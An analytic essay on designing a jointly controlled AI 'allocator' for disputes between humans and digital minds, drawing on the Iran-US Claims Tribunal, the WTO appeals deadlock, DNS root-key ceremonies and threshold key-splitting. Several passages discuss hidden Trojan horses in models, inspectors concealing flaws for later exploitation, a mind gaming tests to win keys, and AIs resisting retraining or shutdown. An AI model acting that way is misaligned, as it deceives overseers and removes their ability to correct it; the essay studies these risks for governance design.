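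In a chamber of three, if the two governments' appointees reliably favour their own sides, their votes cancel out and the neutral member decides. In the full tribunal, a government whose three appointees vote together needs two of the three neutrals to reach a majority of five. It is unsurprising, then, that so much of the pressure in The Hague fell on neutral judges.

The neutral member still needs another member's vote to reach a decision. In a concurrence at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, one member wrote that he would rather have dissented from a ruling he considered full of errors. But his Iranian colleague had already dissented, so there would have been no decision if he had done the same.

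Suppose the neutral member thinks an award of $40 million is right, the claimant's appointee wants $100 million, and the respondent's appointee wants zero. If there is no majority, the claimant gets nothing. The claimant's appointee could refuse to sign for less than $60 million, and the neutral member might agree, because $60 million is closer to $40 million than zero is. The respondent's appointee can prevent this by offering to sign at $40 million. A respondent's appointee who always dissents gives up that option and may cost his side $20 million.

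Appointees can also be useful without controlling the result. Richard Mosk, who was an American-appointed judge in The Hague, explains in *The Role of Party-Appointed Arbitrators in International Arbitration* (Mosk, 1988) that they make sure the other members understand their side's arguments and customs. They may also make a defeat easier to accept. He quotes a New York court's standard that such an arbitrator may be partisan "but not dishonest."

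### A court that one member could stop

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels that decide trade disputes, stopped hearing cases because nobody outside the dispute over appointments could fill its empty seats. It has seven seats and needs at least three judges for an appeal, and every member of the organization has to consent to a new appointment. The United States, which argues that the body exceeded its powers, began blocking appointments in 2017. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below three, and the body has not heard an appeal since.

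In April 2026 the United States rejected, for the 96th time, a proposal by 130 countries to fill the seats, Kanth reported in *WTO* (2026). The European Union complained in *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) that the organization still does not guarantee binding resolution of disputes with a right of appeal.

A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the empty Appellate Body and leave the dispute unresolved. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void", as Lester explains in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*. By April 2025, governments had appealed 32 panel rulings this way, according to the encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*. In February 2026, the United States also appealed a ruling against some of its tax credits into the void, Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

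In March 2020 the European Union and 15 other members set up an interim arrangement for taking appeals to arbitrators instead. It works without American consent but binds only the governments that join, and the United States has not joined. Seun, in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, expects this arrangement to reveal more about the future of trade disputes than the ministerial conference of March 2026, where reform of the old system received little attention.

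The Appellate Body failed because of its rule on appointments, though nobody threatened or replaced a judge. If humans and digital minds both had to approve each new auditor of an allocator, whichever side preferred the default division could stop the allocator by withholding approval. The Algiers Accords avoid this with deadlines and an outside appointing authority. Each government had 90 days to name its members, those members had another 30 days to choose the neutral ones, and the authority could make the appointments if they failed to.

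### What an allocator could borrow

An allocator's founders could copy this structure for its supervisory board. Humans and digital minds would each choose a third of the members, a neutral third would cast the deciding votes when the two sides disagree, and an outside authority would fill any seat left empty after a deadline. Whether the board should also hold keys to the allocator's hardware and weights is a separate question.

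They could also put resources for enforcement in escrow. In the electricity dispute, 40 megawatts for two days comes to 1,920 megawatt-hours. Suppose the data centre gives an independent grid operator the right to 10,000 megawatt-hours from a power station that neither side owns, before any dispute arises. The operator could then carry out five such rulings for the town even if the data centre refused to cooperate. If the rules required a refill whenever the balance fell below 5,000 megawatt-hours, the third ruling would trigger one, and enough would remain for two more.

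Iran's refusal suggests that the founders should not rely on the data centre to refill the reserve. The account's first $1 billion was safe because the Dutch bank took it directly from money on its way to Iran. The United States later asked to pay its own debts to Iran into the account until the balance recovered, but the tribunal refused. An allocator's charter could make such deductions automatic. If the grid operator withheld 5% of the data centre's 100 megawatts, it would collect 120 megawatt-hours a day and replace the electricity drawn from the reserve for three rulings in 48 days.

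The town should make a deposit too, perhaps of prepaid computing power elsewhere. Otherwise the digital minds could complain, as Iran did, that only one side has to guarantee its debts.

Escrow works less well for rulings about the future. The deposit at the Dutch bank had to cover only a closed list of private claims, but an allocator would never finish dividing resources, and no deposit could cover every later division. An allocator would also have to rule faster than the tribunal did, because digital minds may think much faster than people.

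### Who would be neutral

A Swedish judge is neither Iranian nor American, but it is hard to think of anyone who is neither a human nor a digital mind. A human from another continent has no use for the 40 megawatts in dispute, but would still have a stake in any general rule about how much a digital mind's suffering counts, because the same rule could later apply where they live. An AI system would raise the same doubts as the allocator. A faithful simulation of a human brain would have ties to both sides, and each might think it belonged to the other.

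The tribunal's neutrality rested partly on acceptance by both sides. Van den Berg favours replacing party appointments with a list procedure. In one version, each side strikes three names from a list of nine, which always leaves at least three that neither has rejected. Humans and digital minds could use the same method with a list that included both kinds of candidate. It would be much less fair if humans alone drew up the list and put only humans on it. The method would work better for questions of fact, such as whether the data centre has idle machines, than for the question of how much digital minds matter.

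The other difference is that Iran and the United States were already states, so they could sign an agreement, own the money they put in escrow, hire lawyers and appoint judges. Digital minds can do none of this under present law, so somebody else would have to choose their third of the board. If the company that owns their hardware chose those three members, it would need to win over only two of the humans' three to reach a majority of five without any neutral votes.

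Each government also held something the other badly wanted. Digital minds may one day have similar bargaining power through their work, but at first humans would have to set resources aside for a party that could not demand them. Shulman and Bostrom's argument for compromise gives humans a reason to do this early, because they don't know which side will be stronger later. Digital minds would have little reason to trust the bargain if humans alone could cancel the deposit, and at that stage they could not make a binding promise in return.

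## Joint custody of an AI's hardware, weights and updates

Humans and digital minds would find a bargain easier to trust if neither side could build or alter the allocator alone. Bostrom and Shulman suggest two ways for rivals to build a treaty bot, an AI system that enforces an agreement. The rivals could build it together and make it transparent enough for both to understand. This fails if one of them can't detect a subtle Trojan horse, a hidden function that the other has planted. Alternatively, the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable party could inspect it before accepting it, which gives the designer little chance of hiding anything. But the less capable party may be unable to design a bot good enough for the job, and Bostrom and Shulman think many such jobs would need an AI at least as generally intelligent as a human.

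At present digital minds, if any exist, are the less capable party, because they have no engineers or machines of their own. Digital minds that thought thousands of times faster than people would probably overtake their makers. Humans would then have to design the allocator, and it is doubtful that they could. People don't write a model's weights by hand, and AI companies increasingly use AI systems to build new models. A human team that built the allocator with the newest AI tools might unknowingly install a Trojan horse. If the team used only older tools that it had tested for years, the allocator might be too weak to judge the disputes.

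Inspection also gives the more capable party knowledge that it can keep to itself. Suppose a human design contains ten accidental flaws, and humans find six of them while the digital minds find all ten. The minds can accept the design, say nothing about the other four, and exploit them later. The founders could pay for every flaw that an inspector reports, but that works only if the payment is worth more to the inspector than the flaw. Having several groups of digital minds inspect the design separately might work better if the groups compete for electricity, because each group would then lose something if another kept a flaw for its own use.

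Even a sound design protects nobody if one party can retrain the allocator a week later. For that problem there is a working precedent.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates names, such as the address of a bank's website, into the numbers that computers use to find one another. Extensions called DNSSEC add digital signatures that let a computer detect forged answers. Each key authenticates the keys below it, with a single root key at the top.

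Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the root key under a contract from ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to switch on any of the tamper-resistant devices that hold the key. Seven other people hold shares of a recovery key, and five of them would be needed to rebuild it if the operator's own copies were lost. None of these people may have ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, a company that also helps to run the root zone.

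Each of the two sites has its own seven officers, and another seven people hold shares of a recovery key, which makes 21 people in all. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists current holders from 17 countries, with at most two people from the same country in each group of seven. Any three officers from one site therefore come from at least two countries, but both sites are in the United States.

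The officers normally meet four times a year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. At each ceremony they use the root key to sign a set of working keys, which then sign the root zone for three months. A typical ceremony takes three or four hours, and the organisers call more than three officers in case somebody's flight is late, as IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* explains.

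The protection comes mainly from requiring several unconnected people to meet in one room and watch one another, and secrecy plays only a small part. The published policy gives the PIN for every officer's smart card, which is 11223344. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, each officer keeps the key to a safe deposit box at the operator's site, and the card stays in that box.

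An operator willing to break its own rules could presumably force the boxes open. The policy also requires emergency procedures for a ceremony that too few holders can attend, and holders attended remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic. So the holders can't keep the operator out of its own devices forever, but they make it very hard for the operator to use the key unnoticed, which is a weaker but still valuable protection.

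### The key change of October 2026

The hardest test of the holders' arrangements came when ICANN replaced the root key. Computers around the world had to switch to the new key, and any that didn't would reject genuine DNS answers as forgeries.

ICANN did this very slowly. The officers generated the new key in April 2024, and ICANN published it in the root zone on 11 January 2025 without yet signing with it, so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, could learn to recognise it. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes the rule for doing this automatically, which requires a resolver to see the new key at least twice and wait at least 30 days before trusting it. The old key must also sign the new one. A thief who published a false key would therefore need to keep control of the system for over a month, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out, and the false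 key would be publicly visible the whole time.

According to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key by July 2026. The new key took over on 11 October at 14:00 UTC. Four days later, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was investigating reports of some affected systems. The known failures were small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported that one administrator's mail servers, which ran an older version of the Ubuntu operating system, could no longer look up signed names, so emails got stuck, and that another user's router had only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and the officers are due to delete it that April.

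This is a good record, but the slow pace would be a problem for an allocator. ICANN originally planned to change the key every three years but has changed it only twice since 2010. It postponed the first change by a year in 2017 and retired a replacement key made in 2023 because the hardware had reached the end of its support, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. ICANN could wait because the old key still worked. An allocator with biased weights would keep making biased rulings until its holders finished replacing them.

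### Splitting a key among several holders

In a threshold scheme, an action needs at least k of n key-holders to act together. One way to do this is to gather three officers in a room. Another is to split the key mathematically, so that no holder has anything usable alone.

The usual method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 5. The designer draws the line y = 5 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 5, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 8), (2, 11), (3, 14) and so on. Any two holders can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step and trace it back to 5. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any value. To require four holders, the designer uses a curve that takes four points to determine. Real schemes use enormous numbers and arithmetic that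 wraps around like the hours on a clock, but they work the same way.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the holders can go wrong separately. Let there be seven holders, of whom four must act, and let each be corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least four are corrupt is

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027,

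or about 0.3%. The numbers 35, 21 and 7 count the ways to choose four, five or six corrupt holders from seven.

If all seven keyholders are copies of one digital mind, an argument or attack that corrupts one will corrupt them all, so the chance of corrupting all seven is still 10%. The same holds for seven humans who all answer to one government. In both cases, dividing the key adds no protection, though it makes the arrangement look safer.

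If two of the seven holders are copies of each other and the rest are independent, the chance of capture roughly triples, to 0.9%. With three copies it is 3.4%, and with four it is the full 10%, because the four copies can act without anybody else. An allocator's founders should therefore count a group of copies as one holder. This rule is easy to write into a charter but hard to enforce, because a digital mind could hide its relation to another, and two minds with the same base model but different training might share only some weaknesses. Holders who have nothing else in common can also form a similar group if they share a government, employer or hardware owner.

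### Weights, updates and computers

The root key is a small file that never has to leave its device in usable form, but the computers that run an allocator have to load all of its weights. Holders can protect a backup well by encrypting the stored weights and releasing them only when four of the seven agree. But whoever controls the machines running the allocator may be able to copy the weights, and the keys don't limit who can experiment on that copy.

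Threshold schemes suit updates better. The founders could set the allocator's servers to load only versions with at least four valid signatures. The rule would have to cover the system prompt, any adapter and the settings of any search tool as well as the weights. Otherwise a contractor could tell the allocator to skip reports of distress without changing the signed weights.

A signature still proves only that the holders approved a particular file, and they may not know what it will do. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that collective decisions arise throughout the making of an AI system, from whether to build it at all to the choice of training data, labels and objectives. The paper offers a way to analyse these decisions but no concrete mechanism for making them. Its argument nonetheless exposes a weakness in signing only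 the finished product. If one company chose every training example, seven honest holders might approve the result because they saw nothing wrong with it. The paper would also let each group's influence vary from stage to stage, with the public deciding democratically how much each group gets. For an allocator, that would leave open whether the public includes digital minds.

The holders could at least have their own advisers test each new version. Bostrom and Shulman describe chains of trust in which people who can't check an AI system themselves rely on an authority who can. Holders on both sides would have some reason to sign an update if the town's experts and the digital minds' experts examined it with separately built AI systems and reached the same conclusion.

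Chips could also be put under joint control, at least in principle. A manufacturer might build processors that stop working unless several parties keep renewing a licence. It is harder to verify that a distrusted owner hasn't evaded the rules. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while they are in use. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. One risk is that whoever runs a system can lie about which model is running. Further training can also remove controls inside a model, while controls outside it may survive. This is a reason to put the signature check in the servers rather than train the allocator to refuse unauthorised changes.

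The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods and agreed exactly on five. Ansari does see an advantage in treaties, since several countries can set up a shared body to certify equipment, which no single country could do. An agreement between humans and digital minds could use such a body, if both sides trusted the people and machines in it.

Each side can allow inspections without revealing everything to the other. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that has full access to a private computer, reports whether it found a breach, and then discards its memories of the visit. If its code were open source, everyone could check how it worked. In the electricity dispute, such an inspector could look for idle machines without telling the town anything about the minds' private lives. The town would still need proof that the data centre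 had run the published inspector and not a more lenient version.

### Why keys can't keep the power on

The seven holders can stop an allocator's servers from loading a new version by withholding signatures, but they cannot keep the servers running if the owner of the building cuts the power. This is true even if all seven are honest and willing to sign.

The root key avoids this problem because its devices make signatures in advance and can stay switched off between ceremonies while those signatures remain in use. An allocator has to read evidence and resolve new disputes, so it needs power almost all the time.

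Distributed hosting would help protect the allocator from capture. Developers can already spread even the training of a large model over many sites, at some extra cost, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026). Suppose the allocator has full copies at three sites with different owners, each with a 10% chance of shutting its copy down in a given year and, separately, a 10% chance of tampering with its rulings. If any one site may issue a ruling, the chance of losing all three is only 0.1%, but the chance that at least one tampers is 27%. If two sites have to agree, the chance that at least two shut down and the chance that at least two tamper are each 2.8%. By requiring agreement, the founders would accept a higher risk of a stoppage in return for a lower risk of a false ruling. These figures hold only if the owners act independently.

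### An arbitrator that neither side runs

Joint custody might be unnecessary if somebody outside the dispute ran the allocator. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, offers an AI arbitrator that works roughly this way. The association operates it, so neither disputant can edit its instructions. Both sides must consent to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews its work before a decision becomes final.

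If two companies are in dispute, an operator with no stake is a much better choice to run the AI judge than either company. But in a dispute between humans and digital minds, the human reviewer would belong to one side. The operator would also hold all the control over hardware and retraining that joint custody is meant to divide. If it depended on fees, it might try harder to please a data centre that brings 50 disputes a year than a town that brings one.

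Getting both sides to consent is another difficulty. Two companies that can't agree on an arbitrator can usually go to court, where one of them may do worse than in arbitration. Without a court for disputes between humans and digital minds, refusing to agree would leave the default division in place. The digital minds in a data centre that already had all the electricity would then have no reason to consent.

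### Stopping and changing

Retraining is one of the surest ways to capture an allocator and often the only way to repair one. If the founders let nobody retrain it, any bias from its original training is permanent, but if they make retraining easy, somebody can add a new bias. A threshold scheme doesn't separate repair from capture, because the holders use the same keys for both.

The founders can, however, set different thresholds for stopping the allocator and for changing it. A wrongful stop is obvious at once and ends when the holders restart the allocator, while a wrongful change may distort hundreds of rulings before anyone finds it. The table is again based on seven independent holders, each corrupt with probability 0.1, with the added assumption that each can attend at short notice with probability 0.8.

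| Holders needed | Chance that corrupt holders can act alone | Chance that enough holders can attend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 99.96% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 85% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 58% |

Requiring two keys for a stop and five for a change seems sensible. Two holders could nearly always halt a dangerous fault the same day. Corrupt holders could change the allocation by themselves in only about one in 5,700 cases, and honest holders could still assemble for a repair most of the time.

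But a high threshold also makes changes easy to block, since any three of seven holders can stop a change that needs five votes. Suppose humans and digital minds each appoint three holders and a neutral party appoints the last, much as Iran and the United States balanced their tribunal. Engineers then discover that the allocator has been undercounting the minds' distress for a year. A repair would leave the town with less electricity, so the three human appointees block it, even though nobody has corrupted them. The minds' appointees could likewise block the repair of an error that favoured the minds.

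With a threshold of four, one side and the neutral holder could make the repair, but they could also capture the allocator. Both sides would therefore put pressure on the neutral holder, as happened in The Hague. To ease this pressure, the sides could agree on a set of test disputes, and on what counts as a wrong answer, before anyone knows which side a future fault will favour. A change that corrected a failure on those tests could then need four keys, and any other change five.

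The founders could also publish each new version 30 days before it took effect, so that both sides could test it on old disputes. DNS resolvers similarly wait 30 days before trusting a new root key. For minds running at a thousand times human speed, however, 30 days is 82 subjective years. If a serious fault appeared during the wait, the allocator would need to be stopped or returned to its last approved version. Returning to the last approved version would have been enough to undo the changes to Grok's prompt.

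Bostrom and Shulman suggest another check, in which an earlier saved state of a digital mind observes the effects of a modification and then approves or vetoes it. An old copy of the allocator would probably notice if its successor had begun to ignore distress reports. But it would share any fault the allocator had from the start, and might veto the repair because the repaired version disagreed with it. Bostrom and Shulman also warn of changes that leave a mind unwilling to reverse them. The old copy would therefore be more useful for giving evidence about a modification than for deciding whether to allow it.

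### Who gains from the default division

A low threshold for stopping the allocator also relies on holders stopping it only when something is wrong. But when two sides divide a fixed supply, one of them usually prefers what happens by default when the allocator is stopped, so it has a reason to stop the allocator even when nothing is wrong.

If either side's holders can stop the allocator before a ruling takes effect, the default allocation determines the outcome of every dispute. In the case of the town that asks for 40 of the data centre's 100 megawatts, if the default leaves everything with the data centre, the minds' holders will block any ruling that gives the town anything. If the default gives the town its 40 megawatts, the town's holders will block any ruling that gives it less. With a compromise default of 20, the minds' holders will block every ruling above 20 and the town's holders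 will block every ruling below it, so the town gets 20 however strong or weak its case.

The founders could give the allocator room to decide by choosing a default that both sides dislike. Suppose that during a stoppage the town gets 15 megawatts, the data centre keeps 70, and the remaining 15 go to a neighbouring region. The town's holders would then accept any ruling that gave the town at least 15. The minds' holders would accept any that left the data centre at least 70, so the town could get up to 30. The allocator could therefore choose any amount for the town between 15 and 30, a range as wide as the 15 megawatts that the default sends to the neighbouring region.

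To let the allocator choose anything from zero to 40 megawatts, the default would have to take away 40 megawatts, perhaps leaving the town with none and the minds with 60. That would be harsh on a freezing town and on minds that suffer when they run slowly, and it would also punish an honest holder who stopped the allocator because of a real fault. A moderate penalty and a higher threshold, so that neither side could stop the allocator without the neutral holder, would probably do less harm.

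A better default could be prepared in advance, as signatures from the root key are. The key's operator prepares them months ahead, though each can be valid for at most 21 days. If the operator doubts that future ceremonies can take place, it may prepare more than usual and lock them away, if the managers of both the root key and the working key approve. An allocator could file a set of provisional rulings every three months for cold spells, equipment failures and other likely events. If somebody stopped the allocator, the provisional ruling for the event at hand would apply.

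The default would then come from the allocator's judgement instead of one side's preference, and the owner of the building would gain less by cutting the power. Either side could still prefer a provisional ruling to the one it expected from a full hearing, particularly if new evidence favoured the other side. And if somebody had already captured the allocator when it filed those rulings, stopping it would keep the biased rulings in force. The holders would need a way to cancel them, which would leave only the founders' original default.

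### Whether digital minds should hold keys

So far both sides have had holders of their own. Whether digital minds should have any is disputed.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude says that humans should keep the power to correct AI systems while nobody can verify those systems' values. Training can give a model values that its makers never intended, and neither may realise it. A digital mind that had such values and held a key could block the correction. Bostrom and Shulman think that extra protective measures may be necessary until law enforcement can defend society against AI systems with harmful goals. They also note that ordinary punishment may not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal. A human key holder who sells a signature risks prison, but a digital one might not mind being switched off if its copies would benefit.

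The opposing position is that digital minds have no secure claim to anything if humans alone can alter the arrangement. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI systems private rights, such as owning property, would make humans safer. A capable AI that people can switch off or retrain at any moment has little to lose by resisting them, whereas one that can own things and trade has a reason to avoid conflict. They argue for private rights rather than for keys to an allocator, but their reasoning extends to keys, because a right to 60 megawatts is worth little if humans alone can retrain the allocator that enforces it.

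Defenders of human control can reply that people can own property without sharing control of the courts. Foreigners can hold property in countries where they can't vote, and their claims are usually safe because judges apply general rules. Digital minds could have the same protection, with some resources held in escrow, while humans kept control of the allocator's hardware, weights and updates.

But a foreigner whose property is taken can appeal to a government at home, move the rest of it elsewhere, or warn other investors. A digital mind on somebody else's hardware can do none of this, and unlike the foreigner, it could be retrained to stop wanting the property. The minds' advocates could add that "until we can verify their values" sets no deadline, and that the people who decide when verification is good enough would benefit from waiting.

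The strongest point on the human side is that giving up the keys too early is harder to undo than giving them up too late. Humans who hand the keys to minds with harmful goals may never get them back, but they can pay compensation for waiting too long. Bostrom and Shulman think that AI systems may be owed something for restrictions placed on them for public safety, and suggest preserving copies of early systems so that the copies can receive benefits once the danger has passed.

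Compensation may not make up for the harm, though. A ten-year delay could last ten thousand subjective years for a fast digital mind, which would have to trust a promise of compensation that only those who owed it could enforce. An AI that doubted the promise would have the motive to resist that worries Salib and Goldstein, so humans who insisted on complete control for safety might end up less safe.

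The case for human control over retraining seems stronger at present, because nobody can reliably check what a digital key-holder wants, but it is much weaker for lesser powers. Digital minds could receive every proposed update in advance, test it on old disputes, and hold a key that could delay it once, for a few days, but not block it. The delay would do little to hinder human holders who wanted to make a repair, while a party trying to capture the allocator would have to do so in view of those with the most reason to object. If a fault were urgent, the holders could stop the allocator during the delay, provided that the default division of resources during a stop did not reward whoever asked for it.

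The charter could also specify when digital minds would receive full keys, so that the decision would not depend on human goodwill at the time. It might require a digital mind to pass certain tests, with a mixed board judging the results. Choosing the tests is difficult because a mind that wanted a key for harmful reasons would also try to pass them, and nobody yet knows of a test that such a mind would be sure to fail.
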